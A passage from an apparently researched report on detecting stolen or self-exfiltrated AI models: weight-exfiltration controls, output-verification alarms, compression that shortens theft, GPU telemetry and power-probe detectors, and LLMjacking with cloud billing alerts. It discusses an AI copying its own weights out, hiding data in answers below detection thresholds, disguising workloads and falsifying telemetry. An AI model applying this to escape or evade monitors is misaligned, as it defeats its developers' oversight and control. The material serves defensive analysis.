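An observer on the network can see the size and timing of the encrypted messages between a remote model and its user, as with C2 traffic. TLS adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message, so a longer token produces a longer encrypted message.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that encrypted traffic can reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model. The two Microsoft researchers asked each of 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from message size and timing alone.

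The classifiers worked well on most of the models. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for 17 of the 28, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

That projection goes well beyond the test data. For four of the models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,300 harmless conversations would cause that drop, so "100%" probably means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of roughly that size. That sample is too small to show how many false alarms there would be among 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

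Providers can weaken the signal but have not found a way to remove it. Adding random padding to each message lowered one classifier's average precision across all levels of recall from 97.5% to 92.9%. OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted such padding. Sending tokens in groups of five or more worked better for most models, and some providers already do this kind of grouping, probably for efficiency.

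This result is of limited use for detecting rogue inference. McDonald and Bar Or trained their classifiers on traffic from the same model they were monitoring. The classifiers distinguished one topic from others, not authorised use from unauthorised use, and someone with a stolen password receives the same kind of stream as a paying customer. A company might still use the pattern to find a machine that is serving a model without authorisation, but McDonald and Bar Or did not test this. An agent also needs streaming less than a person does, because it can wait for the whole answer.

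### Secret weights and public weights

A large transfer helps the defender more if the developer keeps the weights secret, because every stolen copy then has to start inside the developer's systems and cross a boundary the developer controls. The developer also knows roughly how much data should be leaving and has a strong reason to check.

Anyone may download public weights from sites that exist to distribute them, so a rogue download looks like any other to the site. The download is suspicious only at the receiving end, and only if the machine or network there has no reason to hold a language model.

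The defences at the developer's boundary therefore protect only secret models. They don't stop a criminal or an AI system from using a public model, and they don't apply to a rogue deployment inside the developer's own cluster, where the weights already are.

### Limits on outbound data

Because the weights are so large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves. If an intruder could send only 10 megabits a second without attracting attention, the 1 TB file would take about nine days to transfer instead of 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about three months.

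Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company limits the rate of outbound traffic from the environments that hold its model weights, and that its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic announced this control on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*) as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that accompanied its Claude Opus 4 model.

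Anthropic called these limits preliminary and gave no figure for the rate. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. In its longer report on the same protections, Anthropic described the control as experimental and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

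The ASL-3 protections also aren't designed to stop some attackers, including states that specifically target the company, and insiders with privileged access to systems that process the weights. An AI system that works inside the company might have access more like an insider's than an outside hacker's.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could copy its weights to an outside server and keep itself running there. It rated the security measures specific to the weights as only a weak mitigating factor. It relied more on monitoring of the model's behaviour and on the lack of any sign that the model had hidden goals of this kind.

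The report also gives the high chance of detection as one reason for reassurance, because starting such a theft would probably take a few highly suspicious actions. However, the company was judging its own model, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A bandwidth limit can't go below the traffic that customers need. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) notes that model providers often let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and the volume of traffic would look normal.

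Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on the fact that a model's answers are almost reproducible. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one with the help of random numbers. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should give the same answer. The check has three steps:

1. The provider logs each prompt and answer, together with the seed.
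2. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of them.
3. Security staff investigate answers whose tokens differ too much from the expected ones.

The second step takes less computing time than producing the answers did, because the trusted server can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, as in the prefill phase. But even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different outputs, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this can tip a close choice between two tokens. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep within that variation.

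Tests of the method covered four public models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, which would slow an attacker by a factor of more than 200. If a provider sends out about 1 TB of data a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

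This is an upper limit on what an undetected attacker could send, and real thefts would probably be slower. The limit holds only if the trusted server and the logs are secure and the attacker can get the file out only through the answers.

The false-alarm rate is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues put it below 1% in their abstract but at 0.01% in their list of contributions. In a 500-token answer, a rate of 1% per token would mean about five false flags, while 0.01% would mean one false flag in every 20 answers. A large provider sends so many answers that even the lower rate would produce constant alarms unless staff had a good rule for combining the flags. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left that rule to each provider.

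Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first token the method classes as dangerous. Within 250 answers, this rule had raised a false alarm on at least 98% of harmless streams for every model they tested. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. The result shows that a limit on leakage does not yet provide a usable alarm, but it does not refute the limit on hidden data from Rinberg and colleagues, who had not proposed this rule.

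Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues then measured how often honest answers from a particular server contain suspicious mismatches, and built an alarm that keeps a running score over many answers. The score rises when mismatches are more common than in the initial measurement and falls when they are not. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is mathematically guaranteed to be at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts, the model and the server software stay the same as during the initial measurement.

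In the tests, this alarm never went off on harmless traffic. It caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Whether it caught an intruder who knew the seed depended on the speed of the leak and on the model. It always caught a leak of about 0.026 bits per token on one model but never caught one of about 0.030 bits on another, whose answers varied more even without a leak. Each test stream ended after 250 answers, so longer monitoring might have caught more.

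A leak that slow would hardly be practical for stealing a whole model. Suppose a provider sends out 1 TB of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, and the attacker controls all of it. At 0.03 bits per token, less than 1 GB would leak each day, so the 1 TB file would take about three years. By then the model might no longer be worth stealing. But the leak could be practical for stealing a password or encryption key, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also warn. A 256-bit key would need only about 8,500 tokens, which a model writes in around three minutes.

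### Compression before the theft

These times assume that the thief has to move the whole file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far a thief could shrink the weights first. A thief can compress much further than ordinary quantisation does, because the compressed model doesn't have to run efficiently and extra training after the theft can repair the damage.

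Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter. After the repair, which used about 0.01% as much data as the original training, the model scored only 1.6% lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. If the trillion-parameter model compressed equally well, its 1 TB file would shrink to about 144 GB, and the transfer in Rinberg and colleagues' example would take 29 days instead of 200.

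The shorter time also helps the thief avoid detection. In Brown and colleagues' model of a theft, the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing each day, so a *T*-day theft succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a 200-day theft succeeds about 13% of the time and a 29-day theft about 75% of the time.

Brown and colleagues suggest that compression of up to 100 times might be possible and that larger models may be easier to compress, but the evidence for this is weaker. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not how well the model worked after repair training. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits, with much less repair training, scored only 48.5% on MMLU, compared with about 25% for guessing.

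This kind of compression reduces the amount of data transferred but not the memory or electricity that inference needs, because the thief has to restore the model before using it. Restoring it also requires GPUs.

### Smaller models

Running a smaller model reduces the footprint more. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter take up 4 GB, transfer over a 1 Gbit/s connection in 32 seconds, and fit in the memory of many home computers. At 50 tokens a second, the text still amounts to about 17 MB a day.

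A rogue operator who switches to a smaller model uses less electricity per token, but the saving is not in proportion to the model's size. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a set of power measurements on H100 GPUs, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters used 7.3 times as much energy per token as one with 1 billion.

Some larger models also save energy by using only part of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. According to *TokenPowerBench*, the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8×7B used about as much energy per token as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, with quality closer to that of a 56-billion-parameter one. The machine must still store all the weights, so this design reduces electricity use much more than memory or data transfer.

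A smaller footprint means less capability. Quantisation to 4 bits reduces performance only slightly, but performance fell sharply below about 2 bits in Brown and colleagues' tests of a method designed for efficient inference. Small models are also generally less capable than large ones from the same generation, and small differences in reliability add up over a long task. For example, an agent that can't recover from mistakes would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time if it got each step right 99% of the time, but only about 5% of the time if it got each step right 97% of the time.

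How much these resource needs matter depends on what the rogue system is trying to do. A model that ran on a single GPU was enough for Guan and colleagues' experimental worm. Surviving for long on stolen or paid-for hardware is harder. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic saw a substantial risk that even Claude Opus 4.6, which is far larger than any model that fits on a laptop, would shut down after an escape because it ran out of money or made a technical error.

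## Whether GPU telemetry and power draw tell rogue inference apart

A GPU running a model draws hundreds of watts, but so do thousands of other busy GPUs in a large data centre. A detector would have to pick it out by the pattern of its power draw and other readings over time. Several studies from 2026 tested this idea with good results, but they were designed to detect hidden training, in which an operator builds or improves a model by adjusting its weights. Inspectors might one day need such a method to check whether companies were complying with an international agreement that limited large training runs. The studies treat inference as permitted, so their detectors are not meant to flag a stolen model answering questions.

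### Readings from the GPU itself

GPU telemetry is the set of readings, such as power and temperature, that a graphics processor reports about itself. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings, taken once a second: power, temperature, how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the speeds of two internal clocks, and the data moving into and out of the GPU. Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the GPU and doesn't expose the user's data, code or weights.

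Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. 867 runs trained an AI model and 352 ran inference. The other 185 did unrelated work, such as physics simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining, or left the GPU idle. They split the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including the average power and whether the readings rose and fell in a regular cycle.

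A classifier then labeled each window as training or not, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

Over five rounds, the researchers also disguised training as other work and retrained the classifier on the disguises. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. On new kinds of disguise, it was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 42.6% on the hardest kind, which the researchers designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

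Rahman and Tajdari expect defenders to keep the advantage, mainly because of energy. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, since the GPU must also calculate how to change each weight. An operator can spread that computation out over time but can't avoid it. This argument doesn't apply to rogue inference, because a stolen model needs the same computation as an authorised copy.

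### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured one Nvidia H200 GPU from outside by clamping a current probe around its power cables and sampling the current about ten million times a second. They recorded 930 ordinary traces, each five seconds long, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Each language model ran inference and three kinds of training.

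Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models it had not been trained on. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Training stood out mostly because writing the updated weights to memory draws less power than the surrounding computation and has a different frequency pattern.

They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference by four methods, and tested the classifier on each method after it had been trained on the others. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three methods and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

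However, the models in this study processed batches of text in a loop and never generated a token, so the recordings contain prefill but no decode. A chatbot or agent typically spends most of its time on decode. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show how well the probe would recognise a model that was generating text.

### A monitor that knows only the declared work

Both of these classifiers learned from labelled examples of training workloads. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learned only from the work that the operator had declared, which was decode, prefill and idling, and flagged anything else. All the AI workloads used a model with 168 million parameters on a single H200, again with a current probe on the cable.

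The monitor used an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits its examples at random. A recording unlike the others ends up on its own after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of declared work, so that 5% of them scored above it. The monitor raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

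The recordings from the test day contained 192 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, four of which were cut short and left out of the results. The monitor detected the other 188, typically within three seconds. An alarm was already active when 47 of these began, so only 141 set off a new one.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The declared inference caused no alarms, but it lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about six an hour.

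The declared work also has to stay much the same. In a smaller check, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of one decode recording, and it wrongly flagged 29% of decode from other days. The full reference, which covered several days, wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode on the test day. A cloud company whose customers run thousands of different programs would struggle to record them all in advance.

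### Authorised and unauthorised inference look the same

None of these studies tried to detect unauthorised inference. Their methods can show that a GPU is running inference, but not who started it, who owns the weights or whether the GPU's owner agreed. A customer who rents a GPU to run a public model and a thief who rents one to run a stolen model of the same design would produce the same readings. They are behavioural twins in Canale and Soulis's sense, so a detector that uses only those readings must flag both or neither.

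Training also gives power draw a rhythm that inference may lack. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre. When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. A detector based on this rhythm caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

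An inference server constantly adds new requests and drops finished ones, which spreads any rhythm in its power draw across a wide range of frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used inference as the permitted background against which the detector had to find training. They modelled inference power without measurements from a real data centre, so real inference might be more regular than they assumed. But if they are roughly right, a power meter on the building would be a poor way to find one rogue model among thousands of authorised ones.

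These classifiers also have gaps in their coverage of inference. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test a server answering many users at once, which is how companies usually offer a model to the public. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged every window of ordinary prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one run of hidden training. The botnet detectors had a similar problem when researchers applied them to unfamiliar traffic.

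### Checking the size of a model

More detailed measurements can distinguish some inference jobs from others. Performance counters record activity inside the chip, such as the number of calculations performed and bytes loaded. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check which model a GPU is running without looking at the model itself.

The study's software, published in sept-usc's *Wave* repository on GitHub, checks whether the counter readings fit a claimed minimum or maximum model size. Its tests use GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three types of GPU, with claimed sizes 25% above or below the real one. Rahman and Tajdari describe the study somewhat differently, saying it separates families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy.

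Such a check might expose a large stolen model on a server that is supposed to run a small one. It wouldn't help if the stolen model were the same size as the authorised one, or if the server had no fixed model, as with most rented GPUs. According to Rahman and Tajdari, reading the counters also makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. That delay rules out constant monitoring but might be acceptable for a short test of a machine already under suspicion.

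### Inference, mining and "DDoS" on one GPU

Mining is the main botnet activity that also puts a heavy load on a processor, so a useful test is whether a GPU's readings distinguish it from inference. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) seem to answer this in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*. They took 20 readings ten times a second on Nvidia L40S GPUs under six workloads, including training, inference, a "miner" and a "DDoS" attack. All six had distinct average readings. For example, training drew 349 watts, the miner 87 and an idle GPU 45.

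The workloads were not very realistic, though:

- The inference workload was a network with only two layers, which paused for 40 milliseconds between batches. It was not a language model.
- The miner ran no mining software. It used the same matrix multiplication as the training workload.
- The "DDoS" workload repeatedly copied 1 GB of data from the GPU to the computer's main memory, to imitate the theft of weights. A bot in a real DDoS attack floods a target with network traffic, which doesn't require a GPU.

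Some of the readings are also hard to explain. Recorded GPU utilisation was 99.7% during training but 0% during mining, although both workloads ran the same calculation. Benda and colleagues regard zero utilisation with high clock speeds as typical of mining, but a recording fault could also explain the zero. In the "DDoS" workload, the GPU's recorded sending rate averaged 603 KB a second. At that rate it would have sent about 180 MB in five minutes, less than a fifth of a single 1 GB copy. Either the GPU did much less copying than intended or the reading missed most of it.

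Benda and colleagues also report no detection or false-positive rates. Their study shows that a few artificial workloads can produce different average readings on one type of GPU, but it is weak evidence that a defender could tell a real miner from a real language model.

### Machines that should not run inference

GPU readings are more useful on a machine that shouldn't be running any inference, because the defender doesn't need to know whose model it is.

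Rogue inference is easiest to detect on a GPU that its owner has declared idle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 63 and 96 watts on an idle Nvidia A100, with the highest reading just after heavy work. A GPU running a model can draw several times as much. Memory use can also reveal a model between requests, because its weights usually stay loaded. If 35 GB of memory is in use on a GPU that should be idle, the owner has good reason to investigate.

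A rendering machine is harder to monitor because it has legitimate reasons to draw a lot of power and fill its memory, so the defender has to recognise the pattern of the work. Rahman and Tajdari built a version of their classifier that first separates AI workloads, whether training or inference, from everything else, which is the step a rendering company needs. However, their 98.2% accuracy figure is for separating training from everything else. It groups inference with rendering, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier tells them apart.

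A company with no AI workloads would first have to start collecting GPU telemetry and power readings. Engineers experimenting with AI tools would cause some false alarms, but the company could resolve these by asking the engineers.

The most relevant evidence comes from Kimpson, who tested what happens if inspectors forget to record a kind of declared work in the monitor's reference. In a single run with prefill missing, the monitor flagged 100% of the prefill windows. With only decode in the reference, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. Because prefill is a kind of inference, the prefill result also shows that a monitor can flag inference missing from its reference.

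This doesn't test undeclared inference on an idle or rendering machine, because none of the references contained only idling or only rendering. We therefore don't know how reliably such a monitor would detect a model starting to run there. Kimpson also never left decode out, and decode loads a GPU very differently from prefill. A rogue model doing the same kind of work as an authorised one would be much harder to detect.

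Another reason for caution is that the model had only 168 million parameters, about 1/400 as many as a 70-billion-parameter model. A larger model might be easier to detect because it works the GPU harder, but Kimpson didn't test one.

An alarm from this monitor also shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran calculations unrelated to AI. On a rendering machine, a new version of the rendering software might set it off as easily as running a stolen model would.

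The monitor depends on accurate reference recordings of normal activity. Kimpson found that if hidden training is already running when the defender makes these recordings, the monitor can treat it as normal and silently miss it. The same would presumably happen with a rogue model that was already on the machine. The defender can test the monitor by occasionally running a known example of forbidden work and checking that the alarm goes off, though Kimpson found that a damaged monitor can pass this test if the example is too easy to detect.

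### How much work a power meter can miss

If a GPU also does legitimate work, a defender could detect rogue inference by subtracting the declared computation from the total, provided the total could be measured exactly. Energy use doesn't give an exact total, because the energy per operation depends on the format and values of the numbers. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25.

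They calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty could cover if the operator is trying to cheat. Let *h* be the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses, and let β be the most hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of the same capacity. With their measurements, and assuming that the defender can confirm the number format of the declared work, the formula is approximately:

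β(*h*) = min(2.14*h* + 0.26, 2(1 − *h*))

The first expression is an energy limit, which grows with *h* because more declared work makes its expected energy use more uncertain. The second is a capacity limit, since hidden work has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. It contains a factor of 2 because the GPU can do some kinds of arithmetic twice as fast as the declared kind.

β is largest when declared work takes up 42% of capacity, where it reaches 1.16. In other words, the meter can't rule out more hidden operations than the GPU could have performed in the declared format if it had done nothing else. This is an upper limit and may not be achievable in practice. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed could hide at least 0.41. If the defender has much more access, including the ability to run the declared work again under the same conditions, the limit drops to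 0.059.

For a GPU declared idle, *h* is zero and β is 0.26, so even then the meter could in theory miss work equal to about a quarter of capacity. That figure comes from 41 watts of uncertainty about idle power and assumes the lowest-energy arithmetic measured. A language model would probably do much less work on 41 watts, because it also uses power to keep fetching its weights from memory.

The calculation also assumes that the adversary controls the declared work and the GPU's settings. This fits a company trying to deceive an inspector, but an intruder on somebody else's machine usually has less control, so the limit is probably too generous for them.

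### False alarms across a million GPUs

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000,000 GPUs, of which 100 are running rogue inference, and checks each one once with a detector as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's. With a recall of 98.9%, the detector catches about 99 of the 100. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags about 30,600 of the 999,900 harmless GPUs. Its precision is therefore about 0.3% (99 of roughly 30,700 flagged GPUs). If staff needed 15 minutes to investigate each false alarm, one round of checks would take them about 7,650 hours.

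These rates are for detecting training, because none of these studies measured them for rogue inference. The rates for rogue inference could be much worse, because even a detector that recognised inference perfectly would flag every customer legitimately running a model. The table compares the example with two others, all using invented numbers of GPUs.

| Detector and GPUs checked | GPUs | Rogue | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
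| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowed rates, whole cloud | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99 | 30,600 | 0.3% |
| Perfect inference detector, a third of the cloud legitimately serving models | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 333,000 | 0.03% |
| Borrowed rates, only GPUs with no reason to run inference | 20,000 | 50 | 49 | 610 | 7.5% |

Checking only the GPUs that have no reason to run inference raises precision about 23-fold but misses the other 50 rogue GPUs. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, roughly 300 times lower than the borrowed rate, for half of the alarms across the whole cloud to be real.

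The borrowed rate may be too high for ordinary workloads. Rahman and Tajdari report no errors on new runs of undisguised workloads with a classifier trained on all nine types of GPU. But accuracy averaged 97.6% when they tested an early version on kinds of workload it hadn't been trained on, and a large cloud will have many of those.

The rates also apply to a single 30-second window, and a day contains 2,880 of them, so at the same rate the company would get about 88 million false alarms a day. It could reduce the number by waiting for several suspicious windows in a row, as Kimpson's monitor does, or by combining GPU readings with other evidence, much as BotHunter combined different signs of infection. Waiting removes brief errors but doesn't help with a legitimate program that looks like the target all day.

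### Who can trust the readings

Software on the computer collects GPU telemetry, so whoever controls that software can falsify it. An operator could invent readings or replay old ones from authorised work, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because it would still be classifying false data.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a monitoring system would need if the operator can't be trusted. The GPU has to deliver its readings through a path the operator can't alter. It has to sign them so that nobody can replace them on the way to the inspector. The inspector must also be able to verify that the monitoring program hasn't been modified. Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant hardware and verified monitoring software this requires do not yet exist.

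How far GPU telemetry can be trusted depends on who is running the rogue model. A cloud customer normally controls only the software inside the rented machine, so the provider may be able to collect readings from outside it. An intruder who has taken over a company's server may be able to falsify the readings it sends. An owner who knowingly hosts a rogue model on private hardware controls the readings. Inside a developer's own cluster, the readings are trustworthy unless the rogue system has gained control of the monitoring software.

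No one monitors all the GPUs in use. Even chip makers find it difficult to gather detailed performance data from GPUs in the field, according to *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (McDougall, Davies and colleagues, 2025).

An external probe avoids the software problem because the operator can't change its readings by hacking the computer. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that using one requires physical access, protection for the probe itself, and probably continuous on-site monitoring. In both probe studies, each probe measured a single GPU, so it isn't clear whether one probe could cover several. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 16-bit samples a second, which comes to about 35 GB of uncompressed data per GPU per day.

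Checking only whether a machine is idle takes much simpler equipment. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into an ordinary smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's own. During normal work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported, with a typical error of 38 watts. That is accurate enough to notice a GPU drawing 300 watts when it should be idle.

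The plug also measured activity that the GPU readings missed. Some of the disguises kept the CPU busy, so everything except the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. A company with a few GPU servers could cross-check their telemetry against a cheap meter on the power supply. But a meter or probe works only on a machine that somebody has already located and is allowed to touch, so it can't help find a rogue model running in a stranger's home.

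## Cloud bills as an alarm

Cloud providers meter what customers use and charge them for it. A GPU server usually costs a set amount per hour, and a hosted model costs a set amount per token. If an intruder runs a model on somebody's account, the charge eventually appears on the owner's bill. The owner of an infected home router gets no such warning, because most home internet plans cost the same however much data the router sends, and a few extra watts make no visible difference to the electricity bill.

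The person who pays for an account can also check whether the use was authorized, which GPU telemetry doesn't show, by asking colleagues if any of them ran the model. An intruder can't easily falsify the charge, because the provider calculates it from its own records.

### How thieves get access

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, after watching intruders try to use language models through a stolen cloud account. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reports that the intruders exploited a known flaw in outdated web software and found the account's credentials on the server. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services without sending a real prompt. They apparently planned to resell the access through a reverse proxy, a server that forwards many users' prompts to the stolen accounts and hides the credentials from them.

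Customers normally have to ask the provider to switch on a model before they can use it, which Brucato considered a minor obstacle. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that thieves had begun switching on models themselves in their victims' accounts. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig captured were role-play, much of it sexual. These are cases of people using stolen access, not of an AI system running itself.

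Some thefts reported in 2026 didn't require a break-in because the Google keys were already in public apps. Developers had put them there for services such as Maps, as Google's guidance allowed, and the keys later also gave access to Google's Gemini models, according to TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'*. The security firm CloudSEK found 32 exposed keys in 22 Android apps.

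Stolen access is also bought and sold. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes a marketplace that sells it through Telegram and Discord. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026. Because these were attempts against decoys, the figure doesn't measure how many real accounts thieves got into.

### What victims pay

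The best-known figures for LLMjacking are estimates. Brucato's worst case assumes that a thief uses the Claude 2 model right up to its quota of 500,000 tokens a minute, in four regions at once, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. The cost per day is then:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

Sysdig later raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day because the newer Claude 3 Opus cost more per token. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) confirms that Sysdig modelled the original $46,000 figure.

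Losses reported since then make these estimates look plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a small software business that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini, until a thief ran up $82,314 in 48 hours, or about $41,000 a day. TechRadar also reports about $128,000 of unauthorised use at a Japanese company, without saying how long it lasted. But people are more likely to publicise a large bill than a small one, so we can't infer the cost of a typical theft from these cases.

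Billing information alerted some of these victims, but only after most of the damage was done. TechRadar reports that one developer revoked the stolen key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because Google's billing data lagged. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, describes a $14,000 bill at a family tyre shop in Brazil. The victim complains that the billing data took ten hours to appear.

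Sysdig's reports contain little about how victims noticed the theft, partly because Sysdig studied thieves on decoy accounts it was already monitoring. Brucato mentions one sign that doesn't depend on the bill. The victim's applications may stop working, because a thief who uses up the quota can block the victim's requests.

### Logs, quotas, budgets and anomaly alerts

A customer can learn of a theft well before the monthly bill arrives. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers several kinds of warning and states how long they take to arrive.

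The usage log is the fastest alarm. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes between a request and its appearance in the log, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. The log records which account called which model, but not the prompt or the answer. A separate log stores the prompts. Thieves sometimes switch it off, but Sysdig found that this doesn't affect the usage log.

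The log can make a theft obvious even without prices or prompts. In the account activity that Sysdig monitored in 2024, thieves usually sent a few hundred requests a day, but on 11 July they sent 61,000 in three hours. A simple limit on the number of requests would have caught that within minutes, but the customer has to set one up or have somebody read the log.

A quota limits how many tokens a customer can use each minute, or how many servers it can run. It takes effect immediately and caps the loss even if nobody is watching. If the quota in Brucato's calculation had been 1% as large, the worst-case loss would have been $461 a day. But a company that uses a lot of AI needs a high quota, and a thief who takes over its account gets that quota too.

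Budget alerts are slower because they rely on billing data. The customer sets a spending threshold, and AWS checks it against data that it updates at least once a day. Daily budget alerts use the previous full day's spending. Costs can therefore pass the threshold before the customer is alerted, as AWS warns. AWS says customers can also attach an automatic action to a budget, but this presumably has to wait for the same data.

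Cost Anomaly Detection, another AWS service, learns an account's usual spending and looks for departures from it. According to AWS, it runs about three times a day on data that can be up to 24 hours old. By default, AWS then collects the alerts into a daily email prepared at midnight UTC. In the worst case, the customer hears about a theft almost two days after it began.

The table shows what each delay could cost. The last column uses a rate of about $1,715 an hour, the average for the $82,314 theft, although that theft was on Google's cloud.

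| Warning or limit | Delay documented by AWS | Cost by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quota | None | Depends on the quota |
| Usage log | About 5 minutes on average | $143 |
| Daily budget alert | The day after the spending | About $41,000 for a full day |
| Anomaly alert, sent individually | Up to 24 hours | Up to $41,000 |
| Anomaly alert, in the daily email | Up to about 48 hours | Up to $82,000 |

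AWS may now alert customers to unusual spending faster than its documentation suggests. It changed its anomaly detection algorithm in November 2025, and Classmethod's *I tried testing the improvement of AWS Cost Anomaly Detection's "faster detection"* (2025) found signs of quicker notifications in real logs. The documentation still gives a delay of up to 24 hours.

A gap in coverage matters more for LLMjacking. Cost Anomaly Detection doesn't monitor other companies' models used through AWS, including Anthropic's Claude models, and AWS tells customers to set a budget for those instead. In Sysdig's reports, thieves most often wanted Claude models. Anomaly alerts therefore wouldn't warn a customer about stolen use of Claude, however large the charge.

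Somebody also has to act on the alert. By default, AWS emails it to the main address on the account, which may belong to a finance department that assumes the extra spending comes from an engineering team's work. Morin recommends that security staff review unexpected spending as well.

### Ten minutes to start mining

Thieves can start using a stolen cloud account well before the misuse appears in billing data. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which intruders used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on customers' accounts. The miners were running within ten minutes of the intruders' first access.

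The intruders first checked how many servers each account's quota allowed and tested their permissions without starting anything. They then created 14 groups of servers, each with an initial target of 20 servers and a maximum of 999. The server types included some with GPUs. The intruders protected the servers against deletion, so victims had to remove that protection before they could shut the servers down.

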